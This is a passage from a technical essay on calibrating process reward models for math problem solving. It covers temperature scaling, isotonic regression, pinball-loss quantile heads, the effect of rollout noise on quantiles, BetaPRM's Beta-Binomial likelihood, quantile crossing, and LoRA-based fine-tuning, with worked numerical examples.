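Park and colleagues give a different but overstated account of why uniform methods fall short. They write that these methods are "effective only when every instance's prediction is consistently overestimated or underestimated", since they shift or rescale all the scores in the same way.

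Some of the six prefixes at the start of this section have scores that are too high, and others have scores that are too low. All three methods reduce the Brier score, from 0.035 to 0.016 with temperature scaling, 0.007 with binning and 0.001 with isotonic regression. These figures overstate the improvement, especially for isotonic regression, because the methods were fitted and tested on the same six prefixes. Isotonic regression and binning can raise scores in one range and lower them in another. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, isotonic regression can correct any monotonic distortion.

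The claim is close to backwards for temperature scaling, which works better when high scores are too high and low scores are too low than when every score is too high. For example, suppose prefixes scored 0.9 succeed 60% of the time and those scored 0.3 succeed 10% of the time. Lowering the 0.9 scores requires a *T* above 1, which raises the 0.3 scores.

A shared direction of error isn't sufficient for uniform recalibration to work either. If prefixes scored 0.8 in the two-subject example instead had a success probability of 0.6 in algebra and 0.2 in number theory, every prediction would be too high, but the best single corrected score, 0.4, would still be off by 0.2 in each subject. The error floor depends on how much success probability varies among prefixes with the same score. Park and colleagues may well be right that PRMs need contextual calibration, but the argument for it has to be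 based on that floor.

### What uniform methods do well

Fitting a function with one or two parameters requires very little data. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reduced a model's step-level ECE from 0.073 to 0.011 with 100 labels, although that model judged whether a step was correct, which is easier to label than a success probability. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which studies language models that can decline to answer, usually used 300 labelled questions to fit a temperature, which it chose from 311 values.

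Simple functions are also hard to overfit. Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with matrix scaling, a more flexible method that learns a full linear transformation of the logits. Matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 parameters for a classifier with 100 classes, increased the ECE of one such image classifier from 16.5% to 25.5%. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, reduced the ECE to 1.3%.

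Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling but needs more data. The scikit-learn documentation suggests more than about 1,000 samples. Park and colleagues built their calibration set from 500 MATH training questions with eight solutions each, which would give around 80,000 prefixes at 20 steps per solution. But these prefixes are far from independent, because all the prefixes of one question share its difficulty, and at step position 0 there are only 500 different inputs. This matters more for contextual calibration, which has to learn from the same 500 questions how the correction varies with subject, difficulty and position.

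A single calibration map is sometimes nearly enough. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, one calibration transferred across domains, except to code. The paper attributes this to the model reading code without running it, which keeps it from detecting the edge case that will make a program fail a hidden test. If so, calibrating code separately would correct the average score but wouldn't show which programs will fail.

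Uniform methods also mostly preserve the ranking of scores. Temperature scaling preserves it exactly, and isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses two scores. Binning can create ties and reverse scores, as the table showed. Preserving the ranking is useful in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same question and the PRM may already rank them well, but it can be a problem when comparing prefixes from different questions. If a number theory prefix scores 0.85 with a success probability of 0.45, and an algebra prefix scores 0.75 with a success probability of 0.75, no increasing function of the score can put them in the right order.

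## Quantiles of the success probability and the loss that learns them

Even a correction that uses the whole prefix can't distinguish every prefix. Suppose a PRM can't distinguish ten calibration prefixes, which come from similar algebra problems, are at about the same stage, and contain no obvious mistake. Their success probabilities are 0.15, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. What should the PRM predict for a new prefix that it can't distinguish from these?

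The average, 0.655, is the calibrated prediction and minimizes expected squared error. But Park and colleagues wanted to use the prediction to decide how many solutions to sample, and a sample count based on 0.655 is too small for the four prefixes with lower success probabilities. So they also trained the PRM to predict a value that most success probabilities in such a group exceed.

### What the quantiles describe

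That value is a lower quantile. Let *z* stand for everything the PRM extracts from a prefix, and *p* for the prefix's success probability. The conditional quantile at level τ is the smallest value that at least a share τ of the prefixes with the same *z* do not exceed:

$$Q(\tau \mid z) = \min\{a : \Pr(p \le a \mid z) \ge \tau\}.$$

In the group of ten, the 10% quantile is 0.15, the median is 0.70 and the 90% quantile is 0.90.

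The probability in this definition is taken over prefixes, not over completions. A 10% quantile of 0.15 means that at least 10% of the prefixes have a success probability of 0.15 or less. Neither number is the overall chance of a correct answer, which is 65.5% if we pick one of the ten prefixes at random and let the generator finish it.

Park and colleagues call their outer quantiles "confidence bounds", but the range between them measures how much the success probability varies among prefixes that the PRM can't distinguish. A confidence interval in the usual sense describes our uncertainty about one fixed number, and it shrinks as data accumulate. If a single prefix succeeds in 4 of 8 rollouts, a 95% Wilson interval for its success probability runs from 0.22 to 0.78. With 400 successes in 800 rollouts, it runs from 0.47 to 0.53. The quantile range of the ten prefixes would stay at 0.15 to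 0.90 however many rollouts we ran, because their success probabilities differ. Only a PRM that could distinguish the prefixes would give narrower ranges.

Park and colleagues explain the spread in much the same way. Some uncertainty about *p* always remains because calibration data never cover everything and a model's capacity is finite. But the quantiles still come from the calibration prefixes, so if a PRM treats an unfamiliar geometry problem as one of the ten algebra problems, it will predict 0.15 to 0.90, whatever the generator's real chances are.

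### The pinball loss

To learn a quantile, we need a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For level τ, prediction *a* and outcome *y*, the pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y, a) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-a) & \text{if } y \ge a,\\ (1-\tau)\,(a-y) & \text{if } y < a.\end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.1 and a prediction of 0.5, an outcome of 0.2 makes the prediction 0.3 too high, so the loss is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. An outcome of 0.8 makes it 0.3 too low, so the loss is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The loss for an overestimate is nine times the loss for an underestimate of the same size, so minimizing the loss favors low predictions.

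To see how low, raise the prediction by a tiny amount *d*. Every outcome above the prediction now costs τ*d* less, and every outcome below it costs (1 − τ)*d* more. If *F*(*a*) is the share of outcomes below *a*, the average loss changes by

$$d\,\big[(1-\tau)F(a) - \tau(1-F(a))\big] = d\,\big[F(a) - \tau\big].$$

Raising the prediction reduces the loss while less than a share τ of the outcomes lie below it, and increases the loss once more than τ do. The loss is therefore smallest at the τ quantile, where *F*(*a*) = τ. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gets the same result by differentiating the expected loss, and notes that when several values qualify, the convention is to take the smallest. In the group of ten, every prediction from 0.15 to 0.35 has the same average loss at τ = 0.1, about 0.05. Predicting the mean, 0.655, would double that loss.

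At τ = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error whether the prediction is too high or too low, so the median minimizes the average absolute error. Park and colleagues train three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and average their pinball losses. Each training example is a single prefix with one label rather than a group of ten, but the network can still learn the quantiles because the labels of similar prefixes pull the same output up or down.

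### From regression lines to reward models

Koenker credits Boscovich and Laplace with fitting lines by absolute error in the 18th century and Edgeworth with improving the method in 1888, but their work covered only the median. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended the method to every quantile. Sorting the data is enough to find a quantile when there are no inputs, but with inputs there may be only one observation for each combination of their values, so the quantile is estimated by minimizing the pinball loss instead. For a linear model with *k* coefficients and *n* observations, the share of observations below the fitted line differs from τ by at most *k*/*n*, barring unusual coincidences in the data.

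Researchers in reinforcement learning later used quantile regression to predict the distribution of future rewards. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) applied it to reward models that score whole chat responses. Dorka kept an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model frozen and trained linear layers on its features to predict quantiles of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. A second network combined the quantiles into one distribution. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better response, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar design without quantiles.

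Dorka's distribution describes disagreement among people, which would remain even with a perfect understanding of the response. Park and colleagues' distribution, by contrast, would reduce to a single value if the PRM could tell all prefixes apart.

### The median is not the mean

Park and colleagues use the median output as the calibrated score when they compute the Brier score and the other measures. But calibration, as defined earlier, requires the average success probability, which can differ greatly from the median.

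Suppose 60% of a group of look-alike prefixes have success probability 0 and 40% have success probability 1. The median is 0, but the calibrated prediction is 0.4 because a completion from a randomly chosen prefix succeeds 40% of the time.

| Prediction | Brier score | Positive Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mean, 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.096 |

The median gets a better positive Brier score than the mean here because that score counts only overestimates, even though the median assigns a success probability of 0 to the 40% of prefixes that are certain to succeed. The median is also unstable. If 60% of prefixes were certain to succeed instead of 40%, the median would jump from 0 to 1, while the mean would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

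Koenker lists insensitivity to distant values as an advantage of quantiles, since moving probability around within either side of the median doesn't change the median. That is useful for incomes, where a few huge values can distort an average. But success probabilities can't exceed 1, and the values far from the median often make a group's average high or low.

The gap should be larger late in a solution, when success probabilities are more spread out. If the PRM doesn't separate good prefixes from bad ones near the end, the group looks like the 60/40 example.

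We can recover the mean from the quantiles, because it equals the area under the quantile function:

$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid z] = \int_0^1 Q(\tau \mid z)\,d\tau.$$

*Distributional Process Reward Models* approximates this integral with 11 quantile levels. In the 60/40 example that gives 0.35, close to the correct 0.4. Averaging Park and colleagues' three outputs, which would ideally be 0, 0 and 1, gives 0.33. However, *Distributional Process Reward Models* uses the integrated mean only for its own method and scores its quantile-regression baseline by the median. Since the mean minimizes the expected Brier score, this difference alone favors the new method.

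### Rollout noise widens the range

A quantile head learns the quantiles of its labels, which are empirical success rates from eight rollouts rather than the true success probabilities used as outcomes so far.

Suppose a PRM has enough information to determine that a prefix's success probability is exactly 0.5. All the quantiles of *p* are then 0.5, but the label has a standard deviation of √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. The label is 0.125 or less in 3.5% of cases and 0.25 or less in 14.5%, so its 10% quantile is 0.25. Because it has learned the labels correctly, a PRM that minimizes the pinball loss for this quantile will predict 0.25, half the true value.

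The same calculation for other success probabilities gives the following:

| True success probability | 10% quantile of the label | Median of the label | 90% quantile of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom of the scale suffers most. The 10% quantile of the label is zero whenever the chance of eight straight failures is at least 10%, which is true for any success probability up to 0.25. An ideal lower quantile therefore can't distinguish a question the generator solves one time in five from one it never solves. (A low estimate leads to more sampling, so the error is at least on the cautious side.)

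When the look-alike prefixes also differ from one another, the two sources of spread add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{label} \mid z) = \mathrm{Var}(p \mid z) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p) \mid z\,]}{8}.$$

Park and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the observed success probabilities may be noisy, and say that more rollouts would reduce the noise. They would reduce it slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. For a true value of 0.5, the 10% quantile of the label is 0.375 with 32 rollouts and 0.42 with 64. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) derives the same rate for a related problem, where the labels are quantiles estimated from small samples, and predicts a larger bias further from the median. *Distributional Process Reward Models* also lists rollout noise as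 a limitation, especially where success rates are near zero.

A model trained with squared error doesn't have this problem, because the noise averages zero and so doesn't change the mean. This difference is well known in econometrics. Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models*, simulated 100,000 observations in which one input had a slope of 1.105 at the 10% quantile and 2.460 at the 90% quantile. When they added noise to the outcomes, quantile regression estimated slopes of about 1.26 and 2.25 at a noise variance of 4, and 1.37 and 2.11 at a variance of 16. The estimates shift because noise pushes some observations across the fitted line, where they get the wrong weight in the loss.

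A slope measures how strongly an input moves a quantile, so here the noise hid much of the difference between the input's effects on low and high outcomes. Noisy labels could likewise keep a quantile head from learning that some feature of a prefix mainly affects the worst cases. The sizes don't carry over to PRMs, because Hausman and colleagues' noise had the same variance everywhere, while rollout noise is largest at a success probability of 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1. *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable* (2026) notes that errors in the outcome have received far less attention than errors in the inputs.

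To correct for the noise, Hausman and colleagues model it explicitly and fit everything by maximum likelihood. This is easier for PRMs than for survey data because we know exactly how rollout noise arises.

### BetaPRM and the likelihood of the counts

Li and colleagues take this approach with BetaPRM, which predicts a whole distribution for the success probability and trains it on the number of successful rollouts. Given *p*, the number of successes *K* in *N* rollouts follows a binomial distribution. For *p* itself, BetaPRM predicts a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with density

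$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(\alpha,\beta) = \int_0^1 u^{\alpha-1}(1-u)^{\beta-1}\,du.$$

We never observe *p*, so we average the binomial probability over all its possible values:

$$\Pr(K) = \int_0^1 \binom{N}{K} p^K (1-p)^{N-K} f(p)\,dp = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\;N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The last step works because multiplying the two factors only adds *K* to one exponent and *N* − *K* to the other, leaving another Beta integral. The result is the Beta-Binomial distribution, and the training loss is −log Pr(*K*).

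The parameters are easier to read as a mean μ = α/(α + β) and a concentration κ = α + β. The variance of the predicted distribution is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1), so a high κ means the model expects *p* to be close to μ. With μ = 0.5 and eight rollouts, the losses are:

| Concentration | Loss if 4 of 8 succeed | Loss if 0 of 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 2 (all values of *p* equally likely) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
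| κ = 8 | 1.66 | 3.66 |
| κ very large (*p* is almost certainly 0.5) | 1.30 | 5.55 |

A confident prediction gets the lowest loss when it is right and the highest when it is wrong. If every prefix in a look-alike group has a success probability of exactly 0.5, the binomial distribution accounts for all the spread in the labels, so the best κ is very large and the 10% quantile of the predicted distribution is close to 0.5, whereas the quantile head would output 0.25. The predicted mean μ also avoids the problem with the median because it estimates the average success probability.

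The method assumes that the success probabilities of look-alike prefixes follow a Beta distribution. Suppose half of these prefixes have success probability 0.2 and half have 0.8. The true 10% quantile is 0.2, but a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance is nearly uniform, and its 10% quantile is about 0.08. A quantile head doesn't assume a particular shape. The method also needs several rollouts per prefix, because with just one, the likelihood depends only on μ and the data contain no information about κ.

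BetaPRM keeps a PRM's usual output, the probability of "Yes" against "No", as μ, and adds a small linear layer that predicts κ. Li and colleagues also add a penalty proportional to |μ − *K*/*N*| × κ, which lowers κ when the prediction disagrees with the observed success rate. They block this penalty from changing μ to keep it from becoming ordinary regression on the noisy rate. The penalty is never negative, so it can only lower κ or leave it unchanged, although they say it encourages a high κ when the two agree. Even a perfect μ of 0.5 will differ from a rate based on 16 rollouts by about 0.10 on average, so the penalty probably makes the predicted distributions somewhat too wide. It still improved answer selection by about one percentage point.

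### How BetaPRM performed

Li and colleagues trained on VisualPRM400K-v1.1, which has 565,096 solutions to problems with images and about 3.2 million steps, with 16 rollouts per step. They chose it because they knew of no other public PRM training set that includes success counts. (Park and colleagues' published calibration data would also work, since the count can be calculated from a success rate over eight rollouts.) *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, an earlier paper by the same group (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), reports that steps in the dataset had an average success rate of 0.857 and that only 3.57% had no successful rollout. So BetaPRM learned mostly from prefixes that were likely to succeed, where rollout noise is smaller than in the examples above.

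They trained two PRMs from each of four base models: a standard one, with the success rate as its target, and BetaPRM. Each PRM then picked the best of 16 solutions written by InternVL2.5-8B on four benchmarks. The standard PRM chose the solution with the highest average step score. BetaPRM also subtracted a penalty for steps with a large predicted standard deviation. The table gives the improvement over a single attempt, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks:

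| Base model of the PRM | Standard PRM | BetaPRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 7.75 | 9.04 | 1.29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.00 | 8.46 | 1.46 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4.58 | 7.95 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.45 | 9.11 | 2.66 |

BetaPRM won 15 of the 16 comparisons and tied the other. Some of the gains amount to only a few problems. Scores on the OlympiadBench benchmark move in steps of 0.67 points, which implies about 150 problems, so the largest gain there, 4 points, is six problems. BetaPRM's penalty also had two settings, chosen from 15 combinations, while the standard PRM had nothing to tune. The results don't show how much of the gain came from better predicted means and how much from the penalty.

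BetaPRM was about as good as the standard PRM at finding wrong steps. Its F1 score on VisualProcessBench ranged from 0.6 points lower to 1.2 points higher, depending on the base model.

Li and colleagues also used the predicted uncertainty to save computation. Their procedure starts with four solutions and stops if the best one's score, minus a margin for uncertainty, is above every other score plus its margin. Otherwise it returns to a doubtful point in a competing solution and generates four new continuations from there, up to a total of 16 solutions. Compared with always generating 16, the procedure used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and was more accurate in all eight tests (two PRMs on four benchmarks). Without the early stop, it saved only 6% to 18% of tokens and was never more accurate than generating all 16.

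To test whether the learned uncertainty was necessary, they also ran the procedure with a standard PRM as a control, using √(μ(1 − μ)) as the uncertainty. BetaPRM was more accurate in all eight tests and used fewer tokens in seven. They report fewer tokens in all eight, but their figures show the control using slightly fewer for one PRM on OlympiadBench. The control isn't quite fair, because BetaPRM's standard deviation is the same expression divided by √(κ + 1). Its margins are therefore always narrower for the same μ, which by itself makes the procedure stop sooner. Rescaling the control's margins would have shown how much the differences in κ between prefixes contributed.

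Li and colleagues report no Brier score, ECE, or other measure of calibration for these experiments, and they don't compare BetaPRM with a quantile head. Their results support using BetaPRM's uncertainty to choose and allocate, but they don't show that its probabilities are accurate.

A better likelihood can't fix the error caused by generator mismatch, which Qiao and colleagues point out BetaPRM ignores. They also say that Park and colleagues' method trains on rollouts from the generator in use but doesn't explicitly model the PRM's own error. This second criticism seems a little harsh, since Park and colleagues introduced quantiles because the PRM can't predict *p* exactly. The two methods could be combined by fitting a Beta-Binomial likelihood to rollouts from the generator in use.

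Qiao and colleagues' own method, BayesianPRM, also uses counts. It trains several PRMs and weights each by how well its predictions fit the observed number of successes under a binomial distribution. New prefixes have no rollouts, so a small network learns to predict the weights. The method then shifts weight towards the PRMs with the lowest predictions to counter overestimation. The strength of this shift is a fixed setting, so it doesn't adapt to how weak the generator is.

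### When quantiles cross

When quantiles are fitted separately, the predicted 10% quantile can be higher than the predicted median, which is impossible for the true quantiles of a distribution. Suppose the 10% quantile is predicted as 0.1 + 0.5*x* and the median as 0.3 + 0.3*x*, for some feature *x*. The two lines meet at *x* = 1, and beyond that the predicted 10% quantile is above the predicted median. Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, though possibly outside the range of the data.

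*Distributional Process Reward Models* shows quantile crossing in a quantile-regression baseline for PRMs, a linear layer with 11 outputs. Park and colleagues predict only three quantiles, spaced further apart, which should make crossing rarer, but they describe no constraint that prevents it.

The simplest remedy is to sort the predictions. If the outputs for 10%, 50% and 90% are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.80, we use 0.35, 0.40 and 0.80. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) justifies this by noting that if we pick a level at random and read off the prediction, we get a proper distribution whose quantiles are the sorted values.

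Sorting also always reduces the pinball loss. Suppose the prediction for the lower level τ₁ is *a* and the prediction for the higher level τ₂ is *b*, with *a* > *b*. Swapping them lowers the combined loss by

$$(\tau_2 - \tau_1)(a - b),$$

whatever the outcome turns out to be. In the example this is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If the outcome is 0.6, for instance, the two losses sum to 0.145 before the swap and 0.125 after it.

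Other remedies build the order into the model. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, uses positive gaps between neighbouring quantiles, which keep them in order for any input. For example, a median of 0.40 with a gap of 0.15 below and 0.30 above gives quantiles of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70. The distribution doesn't have to be symmetric, because the gaps on the two sides are separate. For success probabilities, we would apply the gaps before squashing the values to the range 0 to 1, since the squashing preserves their order.

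A network can also take the level τ as an input. *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (2024) describes one such design, by Cannon, which constrains the network so that its output can only rise with τ. *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks* (2022) instead penalizes crossing quantiles in the training loss. *Distributional Process Reward Models* uses optimal transport to guarantee that the quantiles stay in order, and BetaPRM's quantiles are always in order because they all come from one distribution.

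Correctly ordered quantiles can still be wrong. The direct check is coverage, or whether about 10% of outcomes fall below the predicted 10% quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* uses a check of this kind, over many quantile levels, to decide when to stop training. But the outcomes available for checking are again empirical success rates. In the example with a true success probability of 0.5, a predicted 10% quantile of 0.25 would look about right because 14.5% of labels are at or below it, even though none of the true success probabilities are.

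## How the quantile head is built and what context reaches it

To calibrate a PRM for a given generator, Park and colleagues first measure how often the generator succeeds from each of many prefixes. They then give the PRM three new outputs and fine-tune it to predict quantiles of those success rates.

### Collecting the success rates

Park and colleagues drew 500 questions at random from the training set of MATH, the collection of competition problems that MATH500 also comes from. The generator wrote eight solutions to each question at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which controls how much its word choices vary and is unrelated to temperature scaling. It then ran eight rollouts from the end of each step to get the empirical success rates. They published the questions, prefixes and success rates.

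Rollouts account for nearly all the cost. If every solution has 20 steps, the numbers for one generator are:

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 500 questions × 8 | 4,000 |
| Prefixes | 4,000 solutions × 20 steps | 80,000 |
| Rollouts | 80,000 prefixes × 8 | 640,000 |

The last prefix of each solution is the complete solution, so a team could check its answer and skip 32,000 of these rollouts. The other 608,000 have ten steps left to write on average, so together they contain about as much text as 304,000 full solutions, or 76 times as much as the original 4,000. The amount of rollout text grows roughly with the square of the solution length, so 40-step solutions would need about four times as much as 20-step ones.

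The question alone is also a prefix, and the PRM has to score it whenever someone sets a sampling budget before the generator starts. This prefix needs no extra rollouts, because the eight solutions already show how often the generator succeeds from the question.

To check its calibrated PRM, a team should hold out whole questions. If it split the prefixes at random instead, nearly every question would have prefixes in both the training and held-out sets, and the network could do well on the held-out ones by memorizing how hard each question was. *Distributional Process Reward Models*, which reused these 500 questions, trained on 80% of them and held out the rest. Qiao and colleagues also split their data by problem.

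### Three outputs in place of two

A PRM of this kind is a language model with a different last layer. It passes the text through a stack of layers, which produces a hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. This is a vector *h* of several thousand numbers. The output layer computes two logits from it,

$$z_{\text{good}} = w_{\text{good}}\cdot h + b_{\text{good}}, \qquad z_{\text{bad}} = w_{\text{bad}}\cdot h + b_{\text{bad}},$$

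and the raw score is the sigmoid function σ of their difference, as in temperature scaling with *T* = 1. In terms of *h*, that is

$$\text{raw score} = \sigma\big((w_{\text{good}}-w_{\text{bad}})\cdot h + (b_{\text{good}}-b_{\text{bad}})\big).$$

Park and colleagues replace this layer with three sigmoid outputs, one for each quantile level τ (10%, 50% and 90%):

$$\hat{Q}_\tau = \sigma(w_\tau\cdot h + b_\tau).$$

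Every $w_\tau$ starts at $w_{\text{good}} - w_{\text{bad}}$ and every $b_\tau$ at $b_{\text{good}} - b_{\text{bad}}$, so all three outputs equal the raw score before training begins.

Here is an example with a hidden state of two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), and no bias terms. If the old weights are (0.5, 0.5) for "good" and (−0.5, 0.3) for "bad", the logits are 1.5 and −0.7, and the raw score is σ(2.2), or 0.90. The new weights for each quantile are the difference between the old ones, (1.0, 0.2), which also gives 2.2, so all three quantiles start at 0.90. Random starting weights would discard what the old output layer had learned.

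The outputs separate during training because each has its own pinball loss. Suppose four of this prefix's eight rollouts succeed, so the label is 0.5 and all three outputs are too high. The slope of the loss is then 0.9 for the 10% output, 0.5 for the median and 0.1 for the 90% output, so the 10% output falls fastest. If all eight rollouts succeed, all three outputs are too low and the 90% output rises fastest. Either way, a first update on this prefix puts its quantiles in the right order, though later updates can put them out of order again.

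The sigmoid makes the worst overestimates slow to correct. The slope of an output *Q* with respect to its logit is *Q*(1 − *Q*), which is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. If every rollout fails from two prefixes with raw scores of 0.5 and 0.99, the second prefix changes its logit about 1/25 as much as the first at the start of training. The logarithmic loss has a slope of *Q* − *y* with respect to the logit, so under that loss the second prefix would change its logit almost twice as much as the first. Park and colleagues' calibration data probably contain many prefixes with inflated scores near 1, so the combined effect of those prefixes on training may still be large.

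### How much of the network training changes

Park and colleagues say in their introduction that they optimize only the new output layer, but in their appendix they describe also adjusting some of the earlier layers through low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices. With the appendix's rank of 2 and scaling factor of 32, the usual form of the method gives

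$$W' = W + \tfrac{32}{2}\,BA,$$

where *B* has two columns and *A* has two rows. Training changes only *A* and *B*. Since *B* normally starts at zero, *W*′ starts equal to *W*, and the three quantiles still begin at the raw score. The appendix also specifies a dropout rate of 0.1, which means that training randomly blanks out a tenth of the inputs to the added term to limit overfitting.

According to the appendix, LoRA adapts the query and value matrices in every fourth layer. These matrices are part of attention, which lets the network use earlier text as it processes each word. The query matrix helps determine which earlier words to use, and the value matrix determines what information to take from them. Adapting both lets the calibrated PRM draw different information from the question and earlier steps.

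The low-rank updates and the three new outputs add few trainable weights compared with the model's seven billion. In a network with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and a hidden state of 3,584 numbers, one query matrix has about 12.8 million weights and its rank-2 update has 14,336. Across seven adapted layers, the query and value updates have about 158,000 weights, and the new outputs add about 11,000. This is still more than 300 weights for each calibration question, so overfitting remains possible. The appendix doesn't give the learning rate, batch size or number of training passes, so another team would have to look for them in the released code or tune them on held-out questions.

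Park and colleagues write in the appendix that LoRA makes the original and calibrated scores available in a single forward pass, which fits the introduction's account better. They use the calibrated score to set the budget and the original one to rank the solutions. Getting both scores in one pass would be easy if only the output layer changed, since the old and new layers could use the same *h*. But once LoRA changes one layer's attention, every later hidden state changes, so recovering the original score means running the later layers again without the update. Even so, the appendix gives specific settings for the adapted layers, so a team trying to reproduce the results should probably start with them.

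The choice may well affect the results. *Distributional Process Reward Models* trained only a linear layer for its quantile-regression baseline and froze the rest of the PRM. Averaged over six generators, this baseline reduced the Brier score by 25% on the MATH questions and 47% on AIME, compared with average reductions of 40% and 83% calculated from Park and colleagues' published scores. The linear layer did worse even though it had trained on most of the MATH test questions, which suggests that it was too limited or poorly trained rather than overfitted.

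However, the two papers report different raw Brier scores for the same PRM and generators (for example, 0.35 and 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH), so their tests can't have been identical. The baseline also predicted 11 quantiles instead of three. A fair test would train both versions on the same data and score them on the same prefixes.

Qiao and colleagues updated the whole language model along with their new output layers. This took about 20 hours on four H100 GPUs and used a far larger training set.

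Fast inference software may also not support a custom output layer. Park and colleagues generated their rollouts with vLLM, a program that speeds up language models, but vLLM didn't support their modified PRM. Their beam search needed a PRM score for every candidate prefix, and one search over 500 questions took about ten hours.

### How the subject and the step number reach the head

The new outputs receive nothing except the hidden state. Written out in full, each one is

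$$\hat{Q}_\tau(q, x_{1:t}) = \sigma\big(w_\tau\cdot h(q, x_{1:t}) + b_\tau\big),$$

with no separate input for a task category or a step number. When Park and colleagues say that fine-tuning captures question categories and the position of the current step, they mean that the network can work these out from the text. This is implicit conditioning.

The network can usually infer a problem's subject easily from words like "triangle" or "remainder". Difficulty is harder to infer because the text doesn't state it. A question's style may indicate its source dataset, but all 500 calibration questions came from MATH, so the network couldn't learn a separate correction for AIME.

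The network receives the whole prefix with its word order, so it could in principle determine the step position by counting the steps. It has no direct information about how many steps remain and can only estimate this from how close the work seems to an answer.

*h* can contain information that is hard to use. A linear output layer multiplies each number in *h* by a weight and adds up the results. If one of those numbers tracked step position, the layer could raise or lower the logit by a fixed amount per step, regardless of the raw score.

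That isn't the correction that noisy scores call for. In the earlier example of early and late prefixes, a raw score of 0.9 implied a success probability of 0.58 early and 0.83 late, while a raw score of 0.1 implied 0.42 and 0.17. In logits, the early correction differs from the late one as follows:

| Raw score | Corrected logit, late | Corrected logit, early | Change from late to early |
|---|---|---|---|
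| 0.9 | 1.59 | 0.32 | −1.26 |
| 0.1 | −1.59 | −0.32 | +1.26 |

The correction has to multiply the raw logit by a number that depends on position, because adding a fixed amount cannot both lower the high scores and raise the low ones. A linear layer can do this only if *h* already contains something like that product. Training with LoRA can alter the earlier, nonlinear layers, so it could create such a feature. This is another reason it matters whether training changed only the output layer.

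Whether the trained PRMs actually use subject or position is a separate question that the design can't answer.

### Making category and position explicit inputs

An explicit version would give the head a category label and a step number. Let *z* be the raw logit, *c* the question's subject and *u* the step position divided by 20. A simple version for one quantile is

$$\hat{Q}_\tau = \sigma\big((a_0 + a_c + a_1 u)\,z + (b_0 + b_c + b_1 u)\big).$$

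The first bracket sets how much weight the raw score gets, and the second shifts the result up or down. Both can vary by subject and position. Each quantile has its own coefficients, which we fit with the same pinball loss as before.

With $a_0$ = 0.075, $a_1$ = 0.72 and every other coefficient zero, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.58 at step 2 and 0.83 at step 18. A raw score of 0.1 becomes 0.42 and 0.17 at the same steps. A fixed shift per step couldn't make these corrections, because it would move both scores in the same direction.

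With one of MATH's seven subjects as the baseline, this version has 16 coefficients per quantile and 48 in total, compared with roughly 168,000 trainable weights for LoRA and the new outputs. This version also makes it easy to measure how much context helps. We could remove the subject terms, refit the model and see how much the error on held-out questions increases, then do the same for position.

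The main disadvantage of this version is that it ignores everything else in the text. If the raw score doesn't reflect a sign error, the 48 coefficients won't correct it, whereas a fine-tuned network might. This version also needs subject and difficulty labels when it is in use. MATH supplies both for each question, but AIME doesn't, so a person or a classifier would have to assign them. Step numbers are also hard to compare across generators, because one that writes short steps has completed less of the solution by step 20.

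More detailed categories would also have less data each. The 500 questions average about 71 per subject, but splitting each subject into five difficulty levels would give 35 categories averaging about 14 questions.

We could get some of the benefits of both designs by adding the subject and step number to the hidden state as inputs to the new outputs. To let position change how strongly the PRM's raw logit affects those outputs, we would also need to supply the product of position and the logit. A simpler option is to write the subject and step number into the prompt and fine-tune with LoRA as before. The network would not have to infer them, although it could still learn to ignore them.

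### A separate calibrated PRM for each generator

The inputs also don't identify the generator, although its writing style may reveal it after a few steps. On their project page, Park and colleagues say generator mismatch is the root cause of the miscalibration, for example when a PRM trained on a 72-billion-parameter model's solutions scores the work of a one-billion-parameter model.

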